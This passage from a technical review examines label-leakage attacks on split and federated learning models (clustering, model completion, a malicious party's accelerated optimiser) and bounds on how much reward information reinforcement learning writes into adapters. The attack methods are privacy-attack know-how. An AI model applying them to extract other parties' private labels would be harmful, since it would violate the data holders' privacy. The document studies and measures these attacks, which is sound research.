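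With one labelled cat and one labelled dog, Liu and Lyu's clustering classified 87.6% of new photographs correctly, close to the whole network's 88%. On cancer images it scored 85.0%, slightly more than the network's 81%. It did much worse on Fashion-MNIST, at 64.5% against the network's 90%. The network's last layer used the same features, so they clearly contained information that the clustering missed. Liu and Lyu got better results on that dataset by first reducing the features to fewer dimensions.

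These attacks work best on encoders that end close to the output. Liu, Xu and colleagues repeated model completion on five datasets, moving the cut three layers towards the input while keeping the total number of layers the same. The attack's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 64.5% on photographs of house numbers, from 79.8% to 64.7% on traffic signs and from 52.8% to 26.5% on CINIC-10, but only from 96.5% to 93.9% on MNIST. The whole model's accuracy hardly changed, so the head now did what the lost encoder layers had done.

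Liu, Xu and colleagues' best result on CIFAR-10 was 43.2%, far below the 80.2% that Fu and colleagues reached on training images, even though Liu, Xu and colleagues gave their attacker the whole picture instead of half. But they used AlexNet, an older design, and their complete model reached only about 60% on the task itself, compared with 82.8% for Fu and colleagues. An encoder from a poorly performing model contains less information for an attacker to extract.

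### Speeding up one encoder

When several encoders feed one head, the head relies most on the features that reduce the loss most. An encoder that improves faster than the others can therefore gain influence over the prediction and then learn more about the task. Fu and colleagues built an optimiser that exploits this. For each weight in the attacker's encoder, it compares the latest update with the previous one and enlarges the step, by up to five times, if both point the same way. It doesn't enlarge the step if the direction has reversed, because a reversal suggests that the last step went too far.

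This improved model completion on all six datasets. On CINIC-10, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 78.2% on training images and from 54.4% to 60.0% on test images. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 80.2% to 84.8% on training images but only from 63.0% to 63.4% on test images, so nearly all of that gain was specific to images the encoder had trained on. Fu and colleagues also used GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that a prediction depends on, and found that the head now relied more on the attacker's half.

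The label holder would have trouble noticing the attack, because the original model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 82.8% to 81.4%, and its F1 score on the breast tissue images went up. An ordinary difference in learning rates between modules could presumably have a similar effect without any attacker.

Adding more parties weakens each encoder's influence. On the breast tissue images, the attack with the faster optimiser kept an F1 score above 0.70 with up to eight parties, but scored 0.64 with ten. When the attacker in the ten-party system secretly added two inputs that overlapped with other parties' data, the score rose to 0.76.

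### Adapters in a language model

The earlier examples trained all of the encoder's weights. With large language models, engineers more often train only adapters, and many firms do this through a web service that hosts the model. Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues (2024), in *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training*, studied the case in which the server may see the texts but not the labels. For example, a social network already has its users' pages, but only a bank knows which users have repaid their loans. The client holds the labels and a small head. The server runs the model with the client's adapters, so it can compute the features at any point in training.

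Zmushko and colleagues fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa-v2-XXLarge on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by positive or negative sentiment, using adapters that made up less than 0.1% of the model's parameters. They plotted the features along the two directions in which they varied most. Positive and negative sentences were mixed together at first, but during training they separated into two clusters that a standard clustering algorithm could find without labels.

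The clusters don't show which group is positive. Zmushko and colleagues describe the attacker as learning all but one bit of the whole dataset's labels. If each of 10,000 sentences is equally likely to be positive or negative, the labels contain 10,000 bits, and two perfect clusters reveal 9,999 of them. The attacker can get the last bit from a single labelled sentence or from knowing which class is larger. Sun and colleagues' attacker uses class size to tell buyers from non-buyers. With more classes, the attacker needs more information, and matching ten clusters to their labels takes about 22 bits.

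Recent research on split language models has focused more on gradients than on trained features. *VFLAIR-LLM* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked attacks on such models, and its two label attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on most tasks. Both use gradients from the first epoch, so they don't measure what the model keeps. In their survey, Liu, Wang and colleagues do describe model completion for the U-shaped layout. The server fits a stand-in for the client's last layers and attaches it to the features.

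Zmushko and colleagues compared features with and without adapters for three language models. Besides SST-2, they used QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and MNLI, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "Accuracy" in the table is the client's own accuracy on the task. "Leakage" is the highest score that any of three simple attacks reached during training. Chance is about 50, or 33 for MNLI.

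| Model and dataset | Accuracy, no adapters | Leakage, no adapters | Accuracy, with adapters | Leakage, with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, SST-2 | 82.9 | 53.9 | 96.9 | 99.1 |
| DeBERTa, QNLI | 72.6 | 51.5 | 96.0 | 99.1 |
| DeBERTa, MNLI | 49.2 | 34.2 | 91.9 | 91.5 |
| Flan-T5, SST-2 | 92.8 | 55.8 | 96.1 | 98.3 |
| Flan-T5, QNLI | 83.2 | 58.7 | 95.3 | 98.9 |
| Flan-T5, MNLI | 73.9 | 34.6 | 90.5 | 85.9 |
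| LLaMA-2 7B, SST-2 | 94.6 | 59.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, QNLI | 77.0 | 53.3 | 95.0 | 85.5 |

Leakage rose sharply in every case. The original weights were frozen, so the change in the features came entirely from the adapters. Zmushko and colleagues then designed a training protocol that reduces leakage.

The accuracy gained by training adapters varied widely. DeBERTa's accuracy on MNLI rose from 49.2% to 91.9%, so its original features were a poor basis for that task. A head using LLaMA-2's original features already classified sentiment with 94.6% accuracy, and adapters added less than three points. Yet leakage on the same dataset rose from 59.1 to 99.3. LLaMA-2's original features contained sentiment, but sentences also differ in many other ways, such as topic and length, and a clustering algorithm could just as well group them by any of these. Fine-tuning probably made sentiment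 the main way the features differed between sentences.

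## Whether the encoder learns the label or only useful features

Attacks on the platform's encoder may succeed because the encoder learned about purchases from the seller's gradients. But they could also succeed if the encoder had learned almost nothing from the labels, because buyers' viewing records may already resemble one another.

Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that encoders mostly extract features, that the head maps those features to labels, and that attacks on encoders work because the natural groups in the data happen to match the classes. They offer estimates of mutual information, a proof, a relabelling experiment and tests that split the network at different points. The proof and the relabelling experiment don't support the claim, but part of it still holds.

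### Information about the label across layers

Liu, Xu and colleagues estimated that the head held 13 to 307 times as much information about the labels as the encoder. Their proof is meant to explain this difference by showing that the information increases from layer to layer.

Let *X* be the encoder's input, *T* the output of one of its layers, and *Y* the true label. There are two ways to add up what *X* and *T* together reveal about *Y*:

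I(*X*;*Y*) + I(*T*;*Y*|*X*) = I(*T*;*Y*) + I(*X*;*Y*|*T*)

Liu, Xu and colleagues assume that the last term, I(*X*;*Y*|*T*), is zero, meaning that the input adds nothing about the label once the layer's output is known. I(*T*;*Y*) is then at least as large as I(*X*;*Y*). But a trained encoder normally computes *T* from *X* alone, so I(*T*;*Y*|*X*) is also zero and I(*T*;*Y*) equals I(*X*;*Y*). If the layer discards anything relevant to the label, the assumption fails and I(*T*;*Y*) is lower than I(*X*;*Y*), as the data processing inequality implies. The inequality does allow information about the model's own prediction to rise from layer to layer, because the network computes that prediction from its layers. It doesn't allow the same for the true label, which comes from outside the network.

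The estimates can't be literally right either, at least for MNIST. Ten equally common digits have an entropy of 3.32 bits, so no layer of the head can contain more information than that about the digit. Liu, Xu and colleagues' clustering attack labelled 85.5% of the digits correctly from the encoder's features. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain at a given error rate *e* with *k* classes: H(*Y*|*Z*) ≤ H(*e*) + *e* log₂(*k* − 1). At the attack's 14.5% error rate, the limit is 0.60 + 0.46 = 1.06 bits, so the features contain at least 2.26 bits about the digit. The head therefore has at most 1.5 times as much information about the digit as the encoder, rather than the estimated 13 times.

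Several parties' features together can carry more information about the label than any one party's features do. Suppose users have two independent yes-or-no attributes, each true half the time, and the buyers are the users with exactly one of them. If each of two parties holds one attribute, neither encoder's features alone reveal anything about purchases, however long it trains. The head receives both attributes, so it can compute the label exactly.

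Liu, Xu and colleagues use the term "model compensation" for the head making up for what the individual encoders lack as more parties join. Much of this may be because each party has a smaller slice of the data, which gives its encoder less to work with and the head more to combine. The head would have to compensate in this way even if every encoder learned as much about the label as its slice allowed.

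### Usable information

If one party has both attributes, its raw input already contains the full bit of information about purchases, but a logistic regression on the two attributes can do no better than give every user a probability of 0.5. If a layer of the encoder computes whether exactly one attribute is true, a logistic regression on its output can predict every purchase, even though the mutual information with the label is still 1 bit.

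Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that captures the difference. Choose a class *V* of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The uncertainty that remains for the best of them is

H_V(*Y*|*X*) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[−log *f*[*X*](*Y*)],

where *f*[*X*](*Y*) is the probability that *f* gives to the correct label after receiving *X*. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best predictor in *V* that ignores *X*:

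I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y*|*X*)

In the example, usable information is 0 bits before the layer and 1 bit after it. If *V* contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If *V* is restricted, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which adds no Shannon information but makes the message far more useful to a reader.

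Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information. Xu and colleagues proved that the error in estimating it shrinks as the number of examples grows, if *V* isn't too complex. Estimators of mutual information are unreliable for data with many dimensions, and one common type can't return more than the logarithm of the batch size.

If Liu, Xu and colleagues' estimates are interpreted as measuring usable information, they show that the head makes the label much easier to extract, but the encoder may also have made it easier.

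### The relabelled tasks

If encoders learn labels, attacks should still work when the labels don't match the natural groups in the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this by giving each dataset three new sets of labels. They made these by merging classes, because renaming them would have left the labels matching the natural groups. One new MNIST task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and one new CIFAR-10 task had five classes, such as cats with dogs and automobiles with trucks. They trained new models on these tasks, kept the accuracy of the whole model about the same as before, and repeated the attacks.

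Before rescaling, the model completion attack was about as accurate on odd and even (93.3%) as on the ten digits (93.90%). Liu, Xu and colleagues report 18.66% for odd and even because they rescaled the scores on the new tasks to account for guessing, which succeeds more often when there are fewer classes. They divided the attack's accuracy by the accuracy of guessing on the new task, then multiplied by the accuracy of guessing on the original one. For odd and even, that means dividing by 50% and multiplying by 10%, so even a perfect attack scores only 20%.

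The next table does this for the two new tasks described above. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Highest possible score | Clustering, reported | Clustering, plain accuracy | Completion, reported | Completion, plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 100 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| MNIST, odd or even | 20 | 17.0 | 85.0 | 18.7 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 100 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
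| CIFAR-10, five classes | 50 | 17.3 | 34.6 | 23.5 | 47.0 |

With fewer classes, the attacks were almost as accurate as before on MNIST and more accurate on CIFAR-10. Guessing is also easier with fewer classes, so a reasonable and common adjustment is to measure how much of the distance between chance and a perfect score an attack covers. For model completion, this fell only from 93% with the ten digits to 87% with odd and even, and on CIFAR-10 it rose from 22% with ten classes to 34% with five.

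Liu, Xu and colleagues rescaled the accuracy of the attacks but not that of the whole model, which made the difference between them look larger. The model for odd and even digits was about 97% accurate. With the same rescaling, its accuracy would have been about 19.5%, barely above the attack's 18.7%.

They also found that the attack scores fell along with the mutual information between inputs and labels. Both had to fall, because merging ten digits into two classes cuts the entropy of the label from 3.32 bits to 1 and the highest possible attack score from 100% to 20%.

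The odd-or-even result is evidence that the encoder learned from the labels. A 3 looks more like an 8 than like a 1, so images of digits don't naturally fall into an odd group and an even group. If clustering the features recovers odd and even with 85% accuracy, training has probably rearranged the features to fit the labels. The result varied a lot between runs, though, with a standard deviation of about 21 points in plain accuracy. The five CIFAR-10 classes are a weaker test because cats already look like dogs and automobiles like trucks.

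The clustering attack failed on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Its score fell from 20.5% to 9.6% on the task with the fewest classes, which is no better than chance because the scores are rescaled to keep guessing at 10%. But the attack had already done poorly on the original labels.

### Moving the cut

The tests with different cuts used the original labels, so they needed no rescaling. Clustering and model completion both recovered fewer labels as the cut moved towards the input, although the whole model's accuracy hardly changed. The table shows the percentage of labels that clustering recovered.

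| Dataset | Cut at second-to-last layer | Third-to-last | Fourth-to-last | Fifth-to-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7 | 88.3 | 86.8 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.9 | 28.6 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| CINIC-10 | 44.3 | 24.4 | 17.0 | 13.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 73.0 | 40.6 | 30.1 | 20.5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 55.5 | 54.6 | 49.6 | 36.3 |

They are right only that encoders ending early arrange their features much less clearly by class than those ending late. But this is an effect of depth and doesn't show a fixed division of labour between encoder and head. When a single encoder feeds the head, moving the cut between them only changes who runs which layers, and the network learns the same thing. So a layer that extracts features as part of the encoder doesn't start mapping them to labels when it becomes part of the head.

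The size of the drop also depends on the attack. On SVHN, clustering lost more than two thirds of its accuracy, but model completion, in which the attacker trains a small neural network as a new head, lost less than a quarter. Even with the earliest cut, model completion recovered most of the labels.

These tests can't show where the class structure came from, because even an encoder trained without labels might group cats and dogs separately.

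### Encoders that never received the true labels

*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* comes close to providing the control that Fu and colleagues' experiment lacked, an encoder trained on images without their labels. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained image networks on randomly assigned labels. These labels contain no information about the true classes, so anything the encoder learned about those classes must have come from the images and the training procedure.

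They used data augmentation, altering each photograph every time the network received it, for instance by cropping, flipping or changing its colours. Afterwards, they classified each test image by a vote among the 20 training images with the most similar features, this time using the true labels. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the share of the improvement over an untrained encoder that training achieved without true labels.

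| Dataset and encoder | Untrained (%) | Random labels (%) | True labels (%) | Share of gain without true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 40.6 | 76.2 | 91.3 | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 44.3 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 62% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 16.6 | 42.7 | 68.2 | 51% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 | 18.9 | 46.4 | 59.0 | 69% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 4.6 | 33.4 | 46.6 | 69% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG11 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 43.8 | 63% |

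So between 50% and 70% of the gain needed no true labels. This is good evidence that much of what attackers find in an image encoder is general features, so Fu and colleagues' random-start control probably overstates how much their encoder learned from labels.

Most of this effect came from the augmentation. Without it, training on random labels lowered the ResNet18 encoder's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 40%, when untrained, to 12.4%. The damage grew with depth. After the first of the network's four stages, accuracy fell only from 36.9% to 34.3%, but after the fourth it fell from 36.2% to 14.9%. The random labels had evidently reshaped the later part of the encoder and changed the early part little.

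Augmentation does, however, build in some knowledge of which differences matter to the classes, because engineers treat a cropped or flipped picture of a cat as the same thing as the original. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did not use augmentation in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) because they regarded it as a weak form of supervision.

"What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?" (Maennel et al., 2020) shows that random labels can teach a network something useful. In many settings, a network trained on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels then learned a set of 25,000 different images faster than a network that started from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. To explain this, the paper proves that, for normally distributed inputs, the first-layer weights come to vary along the same directions as the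 data, whatever the random labels are. In a small network, drawing the first-layer filters at random from a distribution with the learned pattern of variation recovered almost the entire benefit.

Maennel and colleagues observed the same alignment with real labels and suggest that small patches of an image are nearly independent of its label. Gradients can therefore improve the early layers of an encoder without teaching them anything about the objective. An auditor can't conclude from large changes in an upstream module's weights that the module has learned what the reward was for.

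Language models provide this control naturally, since their pretraining doesn't use the later task's labels. In Zmushko and colleagues' tests of LLaMA-2 on sentiment, the answer depended on the type of predictor. Fine-tuning improved a trained head's predictions only a little, but it accounted for almost all of the simple attacks' success.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes conditional usable information, which measures what a class of predictors can extract from one set of features beyond what another variable already provides. This measure would suit a comparison between an encoder trained with labels and one trained on the same data without them. If the other variable is the output of the encoder trained without labels, the measure gives what the labels added for that class of predictors.

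### Control tasks for probes

The control tasks that Barez and colleagues recommend come from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang studied probes that identify a word's part of speech from the features of ELMo, a language model. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

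A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have done nearly as well on parts of speech by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks more informative. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4.

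*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise the vocabulary. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the features. This measures both the final accuracy and the effort of extracting the labels, and needs less tuning of the probe.

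Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) provide a control for image encoders in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to classify ImageNet photographs in the usual way and also gave each training photograph a random label. An extra linear layer learned to predict the random labels from the network's features, but its gradients did not reach the network. By the end of training, this layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. A linear layer attached after the network's first layer got almost none right, and one attached to an untrained network also failed.

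The network had received no information about the random labels, but its features distinguished individual photographs well enough for a linear layer to memorise the labels. A probe fitted and scored on the same training examples can therefore appear to find labels the encoder never learned. Model completion largely avoids this problem, because the attacker fits the new head with a few labelled examples and uses it to label the others.

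The control also has to rule out the shortcut that a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state copied from a language model's reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

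In the advertising example, the equivalent test would shuffle purchases among users with nearly identical viewing records. If the encoder had learned only the general rule, a probe would predict the real and shuffled labels about equally well. If the probe did much better on the real labels, the encoder would have retained information about individual purchases.

### Random labels that arrive through gradients

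Training the whole network on random labels tests directly whether the encoder retains label information. The input contains no information about a random label, so if the encoder's features group training examples by their labels, that information must have come through gradients.

*Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues, 2020) expresses the amount of label information stored in a network's weights as I(*w*;**y**|**x**), where *w* is the weights, **y** all the training labels and **x** all the inputs. This is the information the weights contain about the labels beyond what the inputs already provide. It describes what training has put into the weights, which the data processing inequality for a single example treats as fixed.

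They proved that a network can't predict random labels well unless its weights store enough of this information. Suppose each MNIST label has an 80% chance of being changed to a random wrong digit. If the weights contain none of it, the network will get at least 80% of the training labels wrong on average. With one bit per example, the minimum falls to 40.5%.

The stored information also can't exceed the information in the gradients:

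I(*w*;**y**|**x**) ≤ Σₜ I(*g*ₜ;**y**|**x**,*g*₍<ₜ₎)

Here *g*ₜ is the gradient at step *t*, and each term counts only the information that gradient adds to the earlier ones. Backpropagation uses the label only at the loss, so, as Harutyunyan and colleagues point out, the gradients for earlier layers can contain no more label information than the gradient at the last layer. This limits how much label information the encoder can receive, but the encoder may keep less than that because the head may store most of the labels.

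Researchers disagree about where networks store such labels. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) cites several studies of image classifiers that found deeper layers do more of the memorising. In one, resetting the final layers to their weights from earlier in training reversed the memorisation. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) cites evidence for and against this view.

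*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* supports the view that memorisation happens in the later layers. Its network had an encoder and a small head with one hidden layer, much like a split network. The whole network fitted every random label, but nearest-neighbour tests showed that the fitting took place in the head, while the encoder's features grouped images by their true class. Anagnostidis and colleagues argue that augmentation produces so many versions of each image that the network can't memorise them separately and must instead learn what they have in common.

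*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence against the view that memorization happens only in the late layers. The researchers gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label. In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, these images contributed as much to the gradients as the other 90% at every layer, not just the last. Each mislabelled image therefore had about ten times as much influence as an ordinary one.

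They then reset one layer of the trained network to its initial weights and retrained that layer on only the correctly labelled images, keeping all other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave the mislabelled images their wrong labels nearly 100% of the time.

When the reset layer is the last one, this amounts to model completion on random labels. The new last layer was never trained on the wrong labels, so the frozen layers below it must have placed a cat labelled "truck" among the trucks. An encoder that ends just before the last layer can therefore retain individual labels, which can only have reached it through gradients. This fits Liu and Lyu's finding that encoders containing almost the whole network revealed far more labels for training images than for new ones.

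The result is less informative about shorter encoders, because when Maini and colleagues reset a middle layer, the layers above it stayed frozen and could still contain the labels. They also found that a few neurons, often about five, determined the prediction for a mislabelled image, and that these neurons were scattered over several layers.

Training on wrong labels doesn't necessarily stop a network from learning the general rule. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the true labels can still be predicted well from the layers of networks trained on partly shuffled labels. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models memorised wrong answers to problems such as additions, but probes could still find results related to the correct answer in the hidden layers. The memorised answer appeared only in higher layers. An encoder taken from the lower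 layers of such a model would therefore contain more information about the rule than about the labels used in training.

Memorising random labels also doesn't help a network predict new examples. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks trained on the same random labels agree on the training images but often disagree on others. If an encoder predicts purchases by people outside the training set, it is using features that follow a real pattern, whether it learned them from the labels or from the viewing records alone.

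An extension of Maini and colleagues' test could measure how many individual labels a short encoder retains. Researchers would replace every layer above the cut rather than reset a single layer, train the new layers only on correctly labelled examples, and count how often the network still predicts the wrong labels for the mislabelled examples. Repeating this at each possible cut, with and without augmentation, would show how close to the input the memorized labels reach.

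## How much reward information reinforcement learning writes into a module

In supervised training, every example comes with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, called an episode, and the training algorithm gets only a score for it. A score usually contains less information than a right answer, which limits what any module can learn about the objective, however far upstream of the reward it is.

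### The ceiling on each episode

A label from *K* classes contains at most log₂ *K* bits, or 3.32 bits for ten classes. A pass-or-fail reward contains at most one bit. It reaches that maximum only if the system passes half the time, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) points out, because a result that nearly always comes out the same way is no surprise. At a pass rate of *q*, the reward contains H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits on average, which is 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. Compare two training sets:

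- 50,000 photographs in ten equally common classes: 50,000 × 3.32 ≈ 166,000 bits.
- 10,000 episodes with a 10% pass rate: 10,000 × 0.47 ≈ 4,700 bits.

Episodes also take more computation. The initiative estimates that a language model learning to predict text can gain about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. A reasoning episode can run to more than 10,000 tokens and yield at most one bit.

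Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) derives the ceiling for policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that trained Li, Zhang and colleagues' planner. Let *S* be the gradient of the log probability of everything the system did in an episode. The advantage, Adv, is the reward minus a baseline, such as the group mean in the planner's training. The update is *G* = *S* · Adv. In a large model *S* contains billions of numbers, but none of them depends on the reward. If *R* is the reward function, which the system doesn't know, then given everything that happened earlier in training,

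I(*G*;*R*) ≤ I(Adv;*R*|*S*) ≤ H(Adv)

An advantage that can take *B* different values has an entropy of at most log₂ *B*, whatever the size of the model.

The same reasoning applies to upstream modules. Suppose an encoder feeds a planner that writes 1,000 tokens in an episode. The encoder gets a gradient for each token, but all 1,000 gradients are multiplied by the same advantage, so together they carry no more information about the reward than that one number. If the same reward also trains four other modules, each of them can store that information, but the total across modules doesn't grow.

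### Information that the ceiling doesn't cover

The ceiling applies only to information about the reward function. *S* also depends on everything the system observed and did, so an update can write a lot of information about the environment into a module. For example, a robot exploring a maze may store where the walls are. That information comes from its camera, and the reward only determines whether the route it took becomes more or less probable.

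The derivation also assumes that the episode itself doesn't reveal the reward. In a video game that displays the score on the screen, *S* depends on the reward function too, and the bound no longer holds.

Denser rewards raise the maximum amount of information per episode. A pass-or-fail score after each of 100 steps allows up to 100 bits. A graded score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory contain 32 bits, although the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Thinking Machines Lab says its limit may hold only for policy gradients. An algorithm that also learns to predict its own observations might extract much more from each episode.

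### Rank-1 adapters

If rewards contain so little information, a small adapter should have room for all of it. Engineers often fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. The rank is the number of columns in *B*. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

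Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics problems. With a suitable learning rate, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, while the adapter had 3 million parameters. In supervised training, low-rank adapters fell behind full training after enough steps, apparently because they ran out of capacity.

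Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured that capacity by training adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704. Because the tokens are unpredictable, a model that can encode a sequence in fewer bits must have stored the difference. On a very small model, LoRA adapters held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on two larger models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, held 2.0 to 2.5.

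Capacity depended on where the adapters were placed as well as on their parameter count. Adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stored 1.5 times as much information as adapters of the same size on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the ratio was more than four.

At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter on Llama could hold about 6 million bits, roughly 19 times what the rewards could have contained. Its success is consistent with the ceiling of one bit per episode but is a weak test of it, because an adapter with that much spare capacity would have succeeded even if each episode had supplied ten bits.

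### Training thirteen parameters

A much smaller adapter gives a tighter limit. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called TinyLoRA. It takes the two strongest directions of each frozen weight matrix, combines them using fixed random numbers, and scales the result by a short list of trainable numbers that many matrices can share. The directions come from pretraining and the fixed numbers are random, so only the trainable numbers can hold information about the reward. In the extreme case, one trainable number adjusts the whole model.

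Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, was trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school mathematics problems. Training only 13 parameters raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training 120 raised it to 95%, and training just one added about 4 points. The model attempted each problem four times in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 episodes. Since the 13 parameters were 16-bit numbers, they could store at most 208 bits of information from the rewards for all those episodes.

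The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Morris and colleagues list the untrained model's accuracy as 88.2%, a figure from an earlier study. That baseline would reduce the gain to less than four points. Harder problems give better evidence. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and 55.2% with all parameters trained, so training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the full gain.

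Supervised training did worse at this size, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues argue that a worked solution contains many details that don't matter, such as its exact wording, and that a supervised model has to learn these along with the useful parts. In reinforcement learning, only the features that make an answer correct correlate with high rewards, and the effects of the others cancel over many attempts. However, the supervised model trained on solutions it hadn't written, so some of its difficulty may have come from imitating an unfamiliar style.

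These results depend on the model. Llama barely improved when Morris and colleagues trained fewer than five parameters, and it generally needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen to reach the same accuracy. Qwen may have encountered similar problems in pretraining. The tests covered only mathematics.

### Secrets that reinforcement learning didn't copy

Tan and colleagues also compared what supervised training and reinforcement learning write into the same adapter. They planted secrets in the training data, such as a two-digit code for a fictitious user, that the model could reproduce only from memory. Supervised training used the secret as the target text. In reinforcement learning, the model guessed the secret and got a reward of 1 if it was right.

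Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in two-digit codes and 60% of those in eight-digit codes, while reinforcement learning stored none. A correct guess would have revealed the whole code, but the model rarely made one. For a code that appeared 64 times in the data, it made 1,536 guesses, and at most ten were correct. A wrong guess at a two-digit code rules out only one of 100 possibilities, which is worth 0.014 bits. The model never guessed an eight-digit code correctly.

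Counting zero stored bits slightly understates what the model learned about the two-digit codes. Tan and colleagues count a bit as stored only once the model's loss falls below that of a uniform guess among all codes, which is 6.6 bits. The untrained model's loss was 9.1 bits because it gave some probability to answers that weren't two-digit codes. Training lowered the average loss for the most frequent codes to 8.9 bits. The loss fell more for codes that the model had guessed correctly more often, so reinforcement learning had begun to store them.

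Reinforcement learning stored more when the model could already find the answers. On three-digit additions, which the untrained model got right 77% of the time, supervised training and reinforcement learning both reached around 94% accuracy. Tan and colleagues measured how much better each adapter encoded the answers it had trained on than comparable new ones, then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other additions. This left about 193 bits for supervised training and 57 for reinforcement learning, over 2,000 examples. The ratio is approximate because each figure comes from three runs and the correction varied by tens of bits.

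Those 57 bits are within the ceiling, because the rewards from the model's 48,000 attempts could have carried far more. The additions show how reinforcement learning can store an answer that no reward could specify. The model writes the answer itself, and the reward then makes the whole answer more probable. Encoders trained on labels, such as those that seem to have retained individual training labels, don't depend on the model guessing correctly, because they receive every label.

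### Objections to counting bits

The ceiling is an upper limit on how much a module can learn, and the module may learn less. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges this, and also that some bits are more valuable than others. A bit recording whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful for the task, while most of the bits in a hastily written web comment are not.

A different objection concerns the evidence from adapters. If the amount of information determined the adapter size needed, denser rewards should require higher ranks. Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), using a language model of 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The sets of runs differed only in the reward, which was a check of the final answer, a score for each reasoning step from a separate grading model, or a score for each token based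 on the probability a larger model assigned to it. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved. The untrained model solved 37.5%.

| Reward | Rank 1 | Rank 256 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 55.0 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Each reasoning step (at its peak) | 46.7 | 51.0 | 48.3 |
| Each token | 42.7 | 43.0 | 42.0 |

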